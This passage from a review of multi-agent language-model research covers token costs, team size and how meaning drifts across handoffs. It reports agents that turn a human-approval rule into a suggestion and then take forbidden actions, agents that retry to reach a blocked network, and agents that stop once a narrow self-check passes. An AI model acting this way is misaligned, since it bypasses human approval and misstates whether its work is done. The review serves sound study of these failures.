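These teams had no lead agent. Members posted results to a shared forum and built on each other's results. When the researchers replaced the forum with a manager who assigned all the work, the teams did worse than independent agents on the three tasks reported, because workers had to wait for the manager and could not learn from each other directly. A lead agent did help in the financial tasks that Kim and colleagues used, by dividing up the search and combining the findings.

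The budget was measured in agent running time, so equal budgets may not mean equal tokens. The results rest on only about ten teams per task and one to five runs of each larger team size. Without an automatic score, someone would have to choose among ten teams' answers, and a wrong choice could erase the gain.

Comparisons in money are rarer. *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) compared a team of agents with a single Claude Code agent, both using the same model, on speeding up a piece of chip code. After each had spent $300, the team's code ran 2.13 times as fast as the original and the single agent's ran 1.65 times as fast. In a second test, on software for running a language model on two Macs, the two were close after $200. The single agent led on the workload it had been tuning for, and the team led on two workloads neither had seen. The team then spent another $309 within the same 20-hour deadline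 and finished ahead on every workload. A team may therefore be useful simply because it can spend a large budget before a deadline.

In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), teams wrote better programs than single agents but cost substantially more. They also took 3.5 to 3.8 times as long when the lead agent had to wait for its workers.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi names three conditions under which communication can raise accuracy: agents have different information, an outside check separates good changes from bad ones, or different models make different mistakes. The success of the parallel teams fits the second condition. Having different information is not enough by itself. When he divided the evidence for a question among five Llama agents, they reached the right answer through debate only 18.2% of the time, compared with 92.5% for one agent that saw all the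 evidence. All five agents mentioned all of their private evidence in only 6% of cases.

### A theory of when a team beats one agent

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) examines when a fixed budget achieves more when split among many agents than when given to one. Its theory has three constraints: agents can read only a limited amount, messages lose information, and similar agents make the same mistakes.

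Consider a yes-or-no question. Liu and colleagues measure an agent's edge over guessing on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is always right, so an edge of 0.2 means 60% accuracy. Suppose that giving one agent a budget x produces an edge of k × x^β. A large β means that one agent benefits greatly from more computation. Now arrange many agents in a tree, where each node takes a majority vote of the few below it and passes the result up. While the edge is small, each layer multiplies it by a roughly constant factor, so N agents at the bottom multiply it by about N^s. If they share a total budget B, then

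team's edge ≈ k × (B ÷ N)^β × N^s = k × B^β × N^(s − β)

One agent with the whole budget B has an edge of k × B^β, so the team outperforms it exactly when s > β, until the team's accuracy approaches a ceiling.

The value of s depends on how well the team communicates and how often its members make the same errors. If each node takes a majority vote of three, messages are perfect and mistakes are independent, each layer multiplies a small edge by 1.5, which gives s = 0.37. A team then beats one agent only if doubling the single agent's budget would raise its edge by less than about 29%. If the three agents share an outcome half the time, s falls to 0.20 and the 29% threshold falls to about 15%. If mistakes are independent but a node misreads more than one vote in six, each layer shrinks the edge, and a deep enough tree does no better than chance.

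Liu and colleagues tested these predictions in simulations built on the same assumptions. They also argue that the theory fits the results of Kim and colleagues, but they did not measure β or s for real agents. For now, the theory is more useful for identifying what limits a team than for calculating whether to use one.

### How large a team should be

More agents bring more messages. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the average number of turns used by teams of n agents:

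turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The curve predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. From this they conclude that, on a fixed budget, each agent in a team of more than three or four has too little room to reason. Their test of larger teams gave less clear results. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance on one benchmark peaked at seven agents, while with Gemini 2.5 Pro the decentralised teams peaked with fewer agents.

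The best group size also depends on each agent's token limit. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) models a debate in which each agent must use some of its limited tokens to read the question and the other agents' messages. Adding agents provides more ideas but leaves each one fewer tokens for thinking, so an intermediate size works best. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they divided 100 agents into teams. Ten teams of ten did best on three of the four tasks, and two teams of 50 did best on the fourth.

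Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested teams of 1 to 32 agents on building eight web applications. For most applications, the average number of tokens per agent was lowest at about eight agents, but the team's total tokens rose with every increase in team size.

A team can be expensive even when its average token use per agent is low. In a hypothetical case where one agent uses 100,000 tokens and a team of eight uses 240,000 in total, the average falls to 30,000 while the bill more than doubles. Wu and colleagues also did not use application quality to choose the optimum. Their result therefore does not show that eight agents are better than four, and if both teams produced equally good applications, the team of four would be cheaper.

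## Where the extra tokens go and how to save them

A hard task may need many tokens, so *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) counted text as waste only if it could be removed without losing useful work. A model judge marked about 18% of the text written by six recent models as waste, in runs that mostly involved agents working alone. On more than 45% of tasks, one agent's waste was longer than the entire output of another agent that solved the same task.

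### Rereading a shared history

Tokens that agents write are only part of the bill, since agents also pay to read. Suppose the four agents buying pumps share one conversation. The task description takes 1,000 tokens, each message takes 500, and whichever agent writes next first reads everything so far. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) gives a general formula for systems that keep the output of every step:

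tokens read before message k = I₀ + G₁ + … + Gₖ₋₁

Here I₀ is the length of the task description and Gⱼ the length of message j. If all messages have the same length G, then over n messages

total tokens read = n × I₀ + G × n(n − 1) ÷ 2

| Messages | Tokens written | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| 8 | 4,000 | 22,000 |
| 16 | 8,000 | 76,000 |
| 32 | 16,000 | 280,000 |

Going from 16 to 32 messages doubles the tokens agents write but multiplies the tokens they read by 3.7, so the number of messages matters more than their length. Halving the length of all 32 messages would cut the reading to 156,000 tokens, while stopping after 16 full-length messages would cut it to 76,000.

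Some of the context that agents read is unnecessary. *Phase-Scheduled Multi-Agent Systems for Token-Efficient Coordination* (2026) reports that five-agent code-review systems in production used 42,000 to 71,000 tokens per run, and that 29% to 38% of those tokens were context that the receiving agents did not act on.

### Repeated reasoning

Zeng and colleagues sorted the waste into four patterns: restating what is already in the context, fetching the same information twice, padding, and detours. Detours were the largest category for almost every model, but they are waste only in hindsight. For example, it is reasonable for the second worker to ask a foreign supplier for a delivery date, even if the date turns out to be too late.

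Restating and padding are easier to do without. While the model Kimi-K3 worked on software bugs, a judge deleted these two kinds of text from its reasoning before each action. This removed 41% of the reasoning, and the success rate rose slightly, from 89.0% to 89.5%. On a set of general tool-use tasks, the judge removed 46% and success fell from 65.0% to 62.3%. Deleting all the reasoning lowered success to 73.0% on the software bugs and 56.0% on the tool-use tasks. The experiment shows that much of the repetition was unnecessary, but it didn't save money, because the model had already written the text and the judge had to read it.

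### Parallel work on the same code

When several agents write one program, they can duplicate each other's work or make edits that do not fit together. *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) tested agents that coordinate through a shared document instead of messages. One agent outlines a small web application and marks the gaps. Up to five others claim and fill the gaps at the same time, and the software merges their edits. Pugachev ran each of six tasks 50 times in parallel and 50 times in sequence, 600 runs in all, with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

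| Task | Change in time when parallel | Change in code length |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | −21.1% | −11% |
| Markdown editor | −7.2% | −12% |
| Registration form | −7.1% | +10% |
| Dashboard | +29.1% | +98% |
| Pomodoro timer | +35.9% | +82% |
| Algorithm visualiser | +39.4% | +189% |

Pugachev attributes the slowdowns mainly to the extra code, noting that parallel agents took less time per character on five of the six tasks. This is a weak defence, since users want a working application, not more code. Some of the extra code may have been useful, because a model judge scored the parallel versions 25% higher for performance, though 7.7% lower for code quality.

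Automatic merging keeps every edit, but the result can still declare the same thing twice or mix incompatible data types. Pugachev puts the rate of such semantic conflicts at 5% to 10%, based on a preliminary inspection of 60 runs. The same passage gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which cannot average to 5–10%, so the inspection shows that these conflicts occur but doesn't establish how often.

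Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, measured conflicts more carefully. They gave two agents requests that called for incompatible edits to the same code, although one careful design could satisfy both requests. Costs in the table are relative to a single agent given both requests. All agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

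| Arrangement | Both requests satisfied | Relative token cost |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 |
| Two agents in parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 |
| Two agents in parallel, exchanging messages | 20% | 1.42 |
| Second agent starts when the first has finished | 54% | 1.18 |
| Two agents alternating, two turns each | 50% | 1.88 |

In 58% of the parallel failures, each agent's code passed its own tests, but no way of merging the two passed both sets of tests. The team had spent tokens on two working solutions and could keep only one. Messages helped little because agents mostly checked for them at the start and end of their work. They left about a third of the messages unread, and read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit.

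A single handoff worked much better for about the same number of tokens. Even then, the second agent overwrote much of the first one's work in 23% of handoffs. Agents overwrote earlier work more often when they were shown the history of edits, apparently because they mistook those edits for failed attempts at their own request. Mediratta and colleagues chose requests that were bound to conflict, so their figures do not measure how often agents conflict in ordinary projects.

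Handoffs also make agents wait, which takes time even if it uses few tokens. Working in parallel does not always make up for that delay. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol build whole programs, either alone or as a lead agent with workers. On Python libraries, the team finished in 19 minutes instead of 27, at 3.8 times the cost. On programs that had to run as a whole, the team took 40 minutes and the single agent took 39. No test could pass until the lead agent had written the file connecting the parts, and it wrote that file later than the single agent did.

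### Runs that do not stop

A few runs can account for most of the cost. Zeng and colleagues recorded runs of OpenHands, a framework for running agents, on general tool-use tasks, and about 10% of the runs accounted for 73% of all turns. In another experiment, they cut off internet access, and agents kept retrying installations and looking for other ways to reach the network. These runs produced far more text, but the judge marked a smaller share of it as waste because each retry looked reasonable. Judging a run piece by piece can therefore miss that the whole run is hopeless.

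The software around a model can cause the same problem. *SHarP* (2026), which presents a method for removing unneeded parts of an agent's software, describes an agent that lacked the tool for signaling completion and kept working after it had produced an answer.

Agents in a team could also tell one another that the work is finished. In *What Do Agents Communicate?*, Chun and Ahmed (2026) looked for such statements in 41,330 conversations within three-agent teams working on mathematics, general questions and code. The teams ran on two versions of Qwen2.5 32B. The researchers derived five categories of content from 400 conversations, then had GPT-4o label the rest. The table gives the range across tasks and models, and one message can fall into several categories.

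| Content | Share of messages in debates | Share in other teams |
|---|---|---|
| An answer | 64–100% | 46–100% |
| Reasoning towards an answer | 95–100% | 60–100% |
| Verification of reasoning or an answer | 30–44% | 0–26% |
| Reference to another agent's message | 21–50% | 0–30% |
| Statement that the answer is unchanged | 2–16% | 0–8% |

Chun and Ahmed conclude that agents hardly discuss when to stop and so keep refining answers unnecessarily. The low figures in the last row fit this, but they are indirect evidence, because an agent can also show it has settled by repeating its answer. Some of these teams also had a fixed number of rounds, so saying "no change" could not have ended the discussion. The figures were highest in debates, where a judge agent decided after each round whether to continue.

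The two researchers also deleted one category at a time to see how accuracy changed. These results are hard to trust. In one team of agents, deleting "unchanged" statements reportedly raised accuracy on code by 70.42%, from a baseline of 34.88%, although fewer than 1% of the team's messages contained such a statement.

### What one agent should send to the next

Better evidence that stopping depends on the content of messages comes from an experiment that varied only what agents passed on. Huang, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *What Should Agents Say?*, compared five strategies using Qwen3 models of three sizes:

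- the full output, including the model's reasoning
- a shorter answer written with the reasoning mode switched off
- the conclusion only
- a brief summary
- the finished artefact only, such as a plan or a critique

No strategy was best both in a chain of four agents and in a pair whose members each held half the evidence for a question. Sharing the full output used many tokens and was seldom the most accurate. Sharing only conclusions worked fairly well in the chain, where each agent's role made clear what to do with them, but poorly in the pair, where the partner also needed the evidence.

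In the pair, passing only the artefact was often the most accurate strategy, but it used about three times as many tokens as the other strategies because the agents took more turns. Huang and colleagues explain that removing the text around the artefact also removed the cues agents use to recognise that a conversation is over.

Their own format, PACT, keeps the action taken or needed next, the state of the evidence behind it, and the result. In the pump purchase, the second worker might send "compare prices for this supplier" as the action, "delivery date confirmed by email today" as the state and "24 February" as the result. Agents can still reason at length in private. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B. The pair's score measures how much the wording of its answer overlaps with that of the correct answer.

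| What agents read | Pair: score | Pair: tokens | Chain: accuracy | Chain: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACT messages | 61.5 | 4,821 | 73.7% | 19,083 |
| All earlier messages in free text | 50.1 | 8,857 | 68.0% | 32,762 |
| Only the latest message | 54.2 | 5,871 | 71.8% | 21,939 |
| Debate among four agents | 60.3 | 12,258 | 73.6% | 99,676 |

Huang and colleagues report an average saving of 38.7%, but their table shows smaller savings, of 18% and 13%, against agents that read only the latest message. In a test with the smallest model, shortening the message by removing the action and state fields lowered the score from 69.9 to 64.3 and raised token use by 12.9%. The researchers did not test whether PACT solves the stopping problem, because the pair had a limit of eight turns in the comparison of strategies and took four in the PACT experiments.

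The format also had mixed effects when applied to the messages that coding agents carry from one turn to the next. With SWE-agent, which runs a single agent, it halved the input tokens, but the number of bugs fixed fell from 128 to 121 out of 500. With OpenHands, fixes rose from 97 to 115 and tokens per fix fell by 10.3%, which implies that total token use rose by about 6%.

### Comparing the remedies

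**Pruned links.** Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, blocked one link between agents at a time, measured the effect on the answer, and trained a small model to predict which links a team does not need. Removing those links from teams built with four existing design methods saved 20% to 26% of tokens and slightly raised average accuracy. The largest drop in accuracy was 2.2 points, on one set of mathematics problems. Removing links at random usually lowered accuracy. The savings don't count the tokens used in the many runs needed to train the model, so the method makes most sense for a team that will do similar work many times. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSieve*, report savings of 12.4% to 27.8% from another method of pruning links.

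Pruning the text that an agent reads can increase its token use. *SWE-Pruner Pro* (2026) compared its own method, which saved up to 39% of tokens on questions about code, with six earlier ones. Four of the six increased token use on at least one test, in one case by 190%. If pruning removes something the agent needs, the agent may have to look it up again.

**Stopping rules.** Debates often run for a fixed number of rounds, even though agents settle easy questions in the first round, as *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) points out. *HCP-MAD* (2026) instead ends a debate between two agents when they deadlock, either because both keep repeating different answers or because they swap answers back and forth. A short fixed limit may be enough. In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026), accuracy was close to its peak in rounds 2 to 5, and a short fixed limit used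 fewer tokens than two rules that responded to the agents' answers.

**Spending limits.** Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the room that a shared budget leaves each agent to think:

tokens per call = (budget − instructions and repeated history) ÷ (agents × rounds)

If four agents share 40,000 tokens over four rounds, and each agent uses 4,000 for instructions and history, 1,500 tokens remain for each of the 16 calls. A single agent with the same overhead could use 36,000 in one call. A limit can also stop a team before the parts of its program work together. With spending limited to $3 per whole-program task, the single agent that Lyu and colleagues tested passed 67.6% of the hidden tests, and the team passed none. Without the limit, the team did slightly better than the single agent, passing 77.4% compared with 76.2%.

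Limiting a model's reasoning effort looks like a safer way to save tokens. Zeng and colleagues found that raising Kimi-K3's effort from low to high increased its success rate from 69.7% to 78.4%, but raising it from high to maximum brought no measurable gain.

**Caching.** Providers can charge less for text that is already in a model's cache. Lyu and colleagues list prices per million tokens of $4 for new input, $0.40 for cached input and $20 for output. At those prices, the pump conversation with 32 messages would cost $1.44 without caching and $0.49 if every repeated token came from the cache. The saving is smaller if each agent's prompt opens with different instructions, because the agents then cannot share one cached history. Cached text also takes up as much of the context window as new text.

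| Remedy | Saving | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned links (Li and colleagues) | 20–26% of tokens | +0.4 to +1.1 points on average |
| PACT messages in SWE-agent (Huang and colleagues) | 50% of input tokens | −1.4 points |
| High instead of maximum reasoning effort (Zeng and colleagues) | About 38% of cost on tasks solved at both settings | No measurable change |
| One handoff instead of parallel work with messages (Mediratta and colleagues) | 17% of tokens | +34 points on conflicting requests |
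| Caching (pump example) | Up to 66% of cost | None expected |

The rows come from different models and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the remedies. Caching is the easiest to recommend because the model still reads the same text. For agents editing the same code, changing the order of work improved the result far more than adding messages.

### When a low bill means that nobody checked

An agent can also save tokens by stopping before it has fully tested its work. Lyu and colleagues ran a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent on 16 hard programming tasks at an average cost of $5.99. A team of agents cost 275% more and passed 8.8 percentage points more of the hidden tests. In all 17 of the single-agent runs that the researchers read, the agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed. Those checks could be very narrow. In one run, the agent was building a database tool, but its tests never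 connected to a database.

Lyu and colleagues then added an instruction to first try out every feature of the original program, record the results and compare the new program against them. This raised the single agent's score by 6.7 points and its cost by 50%, which suggests that much of the team's advantage had come from extra checking. The median gain was only 1.3 points, so a few tasks account for most of the increase. The instruction made little difference to two newer models. One of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, already worked for longer before stopping, and using a team raised its score by only 2.8 points.

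Chun and Ahmed tried to make teams of agents check their work by sending back any message that lacked reasoning, verification or, where relevant, a reference to earlier messages. They report that this recovered up to 86% of the questions that teams had answered correctly until the researchers deleted part of their messages. On questions that teams had got wrong both before and after the deletion, the average recovery was between 4% and 30%, depending on the task and model. The researchers did not apply the method to questions that teams were already getting right, so it is unclear how many of those answers it would have made wrong.

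Cost per correct result is therefore a better target than tokens per run, but it can still discourage checks that rarely find anything. In the pump purchase, confirming the delivery date with the supplier uses tokens every time and changes the order only occasionally. When the date was already right, a judge reviewing the run could easily label the confirmation a detour. A developer who trained the agents to avoid such detours would teach them to skip the check.

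## How meaning changes as messages are passed on

Shortening a message saves tokens, but the agent that shortens it also selects what to leave out, and the next agent receives only the shortened version.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* gives a formal definition of the semantic drift that can result. Let φ(m) be the intended meaning of a message m, and φ̂ᵢ(m) the meaning that agent i takes from it, which may depend on what the agent has read before. Agent i misinterprets the message if φ̂ᵢ(m) differs from φ(m). Now suppose agents turn an original message m₀ into m₁, then m₂, and so on up to mₖ, which agent k reads. The chain has drifted if

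D(φ(m₀), φ̂ₖ(mₖ)) > 0

where D is some measure of the difference between two meanings.

The formula compares only the two ends of the chain, so it also covers cases in which every agent understands the message it receives but one of them rewrites it badly. Drift in this sense need not be gradual, because one bad handoff can cause it. The definition does not specify D, so a developer has to decide which differences matter.

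### From a rule to a suggestion

In the pump purchase, the lead agent's rule is to ask a person before placing any order over 10,000 euros. Suppose the third worker reaches a checkout total of 12,000 euros. The table shows five versions of the rule that the worker might have received, and what it would probably do under each.

| Version the worker received | Kind of change | Likely action |
|---|---|---|
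| "Get a person's approval for orders above 10,000 euros" | Paraphrase | Asks a person |
| No mention of a limit | Omission | Places the order |
| "Never place an order over 10,000 euros" | Strengthening | Gives up, though a person might have agreed |
| "Keep orders under 10,000 euros where possible" | Weakening | Places the order if it finds nothing cheaper |
| "The manager has approved orders up to 15,000 euros" | Invention | Places the order, citing approval that nobody gave |

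Only the paraphrase is harmless. Weakening is hard to notice because the message keeps its topic and figure, and it can happen in plausible steps. One agent writes that orders over 10,000 euros need approval, which may delay delivery. To prevent the delay, the next agent writes "keep orders under 10,000 euros where possible". This is good advice for a worker who also knows the rule, but the worker receives only the advice.

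In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) produced this kind of change in simulated office tasks. In one task, a reviewing agent noted that the company could not share a document externally without a security approval, which was missing. The handoff message described the approval as a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledged that the approval was missing but asked to send the document anyway.

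In all 1,296 such cases in the experiment, the reviewer had correctly identified the reason to stop. A model then wrote a handoff, and the last agent, a separate model call, chose an action after reading the handoff but not the full policy. When the handoff passed on the reviewer's finding unchanged, the last agent never chose a forbidden action. When the handoff left the missing approval for someone to resolve later, the requirement was no longer binding in 76.7% of cases, and the agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8%.

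These rates show what can happen, but they don't measure how often it happens in ordinary work. The researchers designed the handoff conditions to put pressure on the requirement, for example by placing a deadline before it. They also told the last agent to stop for an explicit requirement but not for a caveat, so softer wording was almost certain to change its behaviour.

### How quickly small losses add up

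Suppose a constraint survives each handoff with probability 0.95. It then survives five handoffs with probability 0.95⁵ = 0.77. For ten such constraints, the probability that all of them survive is 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.08. In general, for n handoffs and c constraints,

P(all survive) = p^(n × c)

where p is the probability that one constraint survives one handoff. To get all ten through five handoffs nine times out of ten, p would have to be about 0.998.

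The calculation assumes that constraints survive independently, that p stays the same throughout, and that a lost constraint never returns. Real constraints often appear in the same paragraph, and an agent that drops the paragraph loses them all. If all ten constraints were always kept or lost together, the probability of keeping them all would be 0.77 instead of 0.08. A tight length limit has the opposite effect, because keeping one constraint leaves less room for the rest.

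The rate at which details survive does not stay constant. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a 195-word news article about library renovations through 100 chains of 100 agents running on Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each agent saw only the previous agent's text and had to share "the important parts" with the next. The researchers tracked 26 details, such as names, amounts and quotations.

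About two-thirds of the details disappeared in the first 20 handoffs, and then the losses nearly stopped. After 100 handoffs, an average of 8.8 details remained. If details had kept disappearing at the rate that fits the first 20 handoffs, with about 95% of the remaining details surviving each one, an average of only 0.1 would have been left.

The name of the city survived in every chain, and amounts of money also lasted well, but hedges such as "likely to increase" had a half-life of one handoff. If instructions change in the same way as news, the figure of 10,000 euros would last longer than the wording about what the worker should do with it.

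### What long chains do to a text

Ghafouri and Ferrara also tested how relaying affects certainty. They wrote ten short texts with the same facts about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very cautious to absolutely sure. The texts started between 2.4 and 7.2 on an assertiveness scale from 0 to 10. After 100 handoffs, the cautious texts had become more confident and the confident ones more cautious, and all scored close to 4.4. When agents relay messages about a purchase, they could therefore make a supplier's tentative delivery date sound firmer and a strict rule sound less strict.

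Another text set out three views on how organisations should handle personal data, and on average fewer than one was still recognisable at the end of the chain. People who read relayed texts in these experiments found them more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered the facts less well. A human supervisor at the end of a chain may therefore have little reason to suspect that content has been lost.

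An instruction to share the important parts encourages agents to leave things out, so a different instruction might preserve more. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) warns of the opposite problem, that telling agents to relay a message "as accurately as possible" may artificially raise the fidelity that an experiment measures.

Invented details can also accumulate. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), small models translated English texts into another language and back 100 times. One text was a news item about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a £50,000 car. In the version produced after ten rounds through Thai, a bus had been fined $50,000. After 100 rounds, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation for colliding with a rock, and there had been an explosion.

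Translation chains through French distorted the texts far less than chains through Thai. Stricter instructions and less random word choice also reduced the distortion. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and few teams translate every message, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. But simple rephrasing also distorted the texts, even though the models were told to preserve the full meaning.

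### From product report to advertisement

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* tests its definition on a more realistic task with only three agents. The first, acting as an engineer, read a technical product report and wrote an interpretation. The second, an advertising designer, saw only the interpretation and drafted an advertisement. The third, a product manager, polished the draft without seeing the report or the interpretation. The researchers ran the task three times for each of five product reports.

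GPT-5 then compared each advertisement with the original report and scored the drift from 1 to 10. A score of 1 meant full agreement, and 2 or 3 meant mild exaggeration. Scores of 4 to 6 meant the advertisement left out constraints, for example by calling a product "beach-ready" when it was waterproof only in pools. Scores of 7 or 8 meant severe inaccuracy, and 9 or 10 meant fabrication.

The average scores for the five products were 5.67, 6.33, 6.33, 6.33 and 7.33. The researchers also classified 61 individual changes, about four per advertisement:

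| Change | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 32 | 52% |
| Exaggeration | 24 | 39% |
| Misrepresentation | 3 | 5% |
| Fabrication | 2 | 3% |

The advertisements clearly strayed from the reports, but the experiment does not establish that the handoffs caused this. Advertising normally leaves out limitations and exaggerates strengths, and nobody had told the agents to preserve the limitations. A single agent writing directly from the report might have done the same. Testing such an agent would show whether the handoffs made a difference, and scoring the text after each handoff would show how much each step contributed.

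### When later agents repair the meaning

In some chains, later versions are better than earlier ones. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) examines how hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) change as agents revise each other's answers. The researchers ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 chains of three on ten topics, including DNA, black holes and the Roman Empire. The models were GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. Every agent saw the original prompt and all earlier answers.

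The researchers split each answer into single claims, compared the claims with reference facts and also had a model judge them. In the three-agent chains, the resulting score for false statements, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, apparently because agents removed some correct details along with the errors.

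Part of the improvement probably comes from the choice of models. The published averages match a fixed order of GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and then Llama, which had the lowest rate of false statements. In a separate test that varied the order, chains ending with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 or 0.338, still well below the 0.422 that GPT-5.3 scored when it wrote first. Comparing GPT-5.3 with itself suggests that somewhat more than half of the improvement came from revising earlier answers.

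Jamshidi and colleagues also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected 35.2% of them, weakened a false claim in 19.4% of cases, left a false claim in place in 21.3%, made a false claim worse in 7.3% and deleted the claim in 11.4%. Weakening counts as an improvement here because adding "possibly" to a doubtful statement makes it less misleading, but weakening a rule does damage.

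Answers that drifted further from the prompt also contained more false statements. Jamshidi and colleagues call drift a major driver of hallucination, but the correlation doesn't establish this, since a difficult topic could increase both. The two measures also overlap because the drift score counts departures from the facts.

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured repair more directly, using 56 small text games with hidden rules. In each chain, eight agents played one round each, and every agent left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. When GPT-6.1 Sol had stated a rule correctly in one note, the next note also had it right 89% of the time. When a rule was missing, the next note supplied it 14% of the time. If x is the share of rules in one note, then roughly

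share in the next note = 0.89x + 0.14(1 − x)

Losses and repairs balance at x = 0.14 ÷ (0.14 + 0.11) = 56%. The actual share in the notes levelled off at about 50% by the fifth round. With the same losses but no repairs, it would have kept falling towards zero.

The agents in both studies could get missing information from another source. The game players could rediscover a rule in their own round, and the models in the hallucination study had learned about DNA in training. The third worker has no other source for a company's approval rule, so if the rule is missing from its message, the worker can only ask for it. Ghafouri and Ferrara found the same limit when they asked one more agent at the end of their chains to present the text to a human reader. The number of surviving details only rose from 8.7 to 8.8.

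### Three ways to measure drift

The cheapest measure uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Software calculates an embedding a for the original message and b for the final one, and then

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Texts on the same subject have an embedding similarity close to 1. In the library chains, similarity was still about 0.78 after two-thirds of the details were lost and the text shrank from 195 words to about 50. The score therefore reflects the topic much better than the details. The words "where possible" would probably barely change it, while a thorough but harmless rewording could change it more.

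A model judge, such as GPT-5 in the advertising experiment, can tell an exaggeration from a paraphrase. But a single score does not show which rule has changed, and it depends on what the scoring guide treats as serious. In Sun and colleagues' study, five model judges examined 240 handoffs. Their majority verdict agreed with rule-based checks 93% of the time on whether a requirement still controlled the next action, but only 65% of the time on who was responsible for resolving the problem. The judges mostly agreed with each other on the second question, so the rule-based checks may have been at fault.

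The third method is to list the constraints in advance and check each one. Liu gave a separate model only the note and asked it multiple-choice questions about the rules, with "the note does not say" as one option. Two different models gave the same answer 91% of the time. These checks show exactly which listed constraints are missing, but they don't detect invented content or the loss of unlisted constraints.

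| Measure | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | Changes of topic | Small words that change a rule |
| Model judge | Exaggeration and invention | Which rule changed, if the score is a single number |
| Checks of specific constraints | Loss or weakening of a listed rule | Inventions and unlisted rules |

A check also has to test whether a rule is still as strict as it was originally. A search for "10,000 euros" would miss the weakening of the pump rule, because the weakened version still contains that figure. A better check would give a model only the final message and ask what the worker should do if the order comes to 12,000 euros.

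Monitoring only the agents' actions can miss damaged messages, because an agent may still act safely after reading one. In one of Sun and colleagues' comparisons, light summarising weakened the requirement in 25% of handoffs, but no forbidden action followed. The damage would matter only if a less careful agent read the same message.

### Forwarding the original request

If every agent receives the original request word for word, the last worker doesn't depend on a series of rewrites to preserve the constraints. If it identifies each of the ten constraints in the original with probability 0.95, it identifies all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60, compared with 0.08 after five rewrites.

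Liu's experiment is the best evidence for this remedy, although its agents passed on the full record of earlier rounds rather than a request. The table shows GPT-6.1 Sol's scores, from 0 to 5, on the ten games where notes lost the most.

| What the agent had to go on | Average score |
|---|---|
| Note written from the previous note and one round of play | 1.65 |
| Note written from the full record of all rounds so far | 3.47 |
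| The full record itself | 4.29 |
| Its own memory, having played every round | 4.24 |

The notes in the first two rows had the same 300-character limit. Letting the writer consult the full record recovered 70% of the loss for this model and 82% for GPT-6 Astra, but only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. For the two stronger models, most of the loss therefore came from summarising summaries, and changing agents was not harmful in itself. Across all 56 games, access to the full record recovered about 61% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol.

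Longer messages use more tokens, and workers that see the whole request may also do each other's jobs. In another test in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, a lead agent divided a market report for a coffee shop among three workers. A model judge found more duplicated work when the workers could also read the user's request than when they saw only their assignments. The test had only 18 runs, but it would be sensible to send the original request with a clear statement of which part each worker should do.

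### Listing the constraints

Sun and colleagues compared free-form summaries passed along several simulated stages with summaries that kept a fixed set of fields. The original requirement was no longer binding in 97.2% of the free-form summaries and 27.8% of the structured ones. The rate of forbidden actions was 31.9% with free-form summaries and zero with structured ones.

They then took 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, and ran each one twice, with and without repairs. Without repairs, the last agent chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. The repair added four pieces of information, and forbidden actions stopped completely. For the pump order, the four entries might be:

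- **Status:** do not place the order yet
- **Missing condition:** a person's approval, because the total is over 10,000 euros
- **Who can resolve it:** the purchasing manager
- **What to do meanwhile:** request approval or look for a cheaper offer

The explicit order to stop mattered most. In a related test, adding only that order cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the missing condition cut them to 73.4%. This fits the agent's instructions, which told it to obey explicit stops and allowed it to ignore caveats.

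Liu's results look less encouraging. Asking agents to keep a ledger of what they had confirmed, ruled out and left open did not help. The score was 1.57, compared with 1.65 for an ordinary note. The two findings are compatible because Sun and colleagues inserted correct entries from the original policy, whereas Liu's agents had to fill in the ledger themselves and often had not worked out the rules. A list can preserve only the constraints its writer knows. For a rule such as the approval limit, the software should copy the list at each handoff so that no agent has to rewrite it.

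### Having the receiver restate the task

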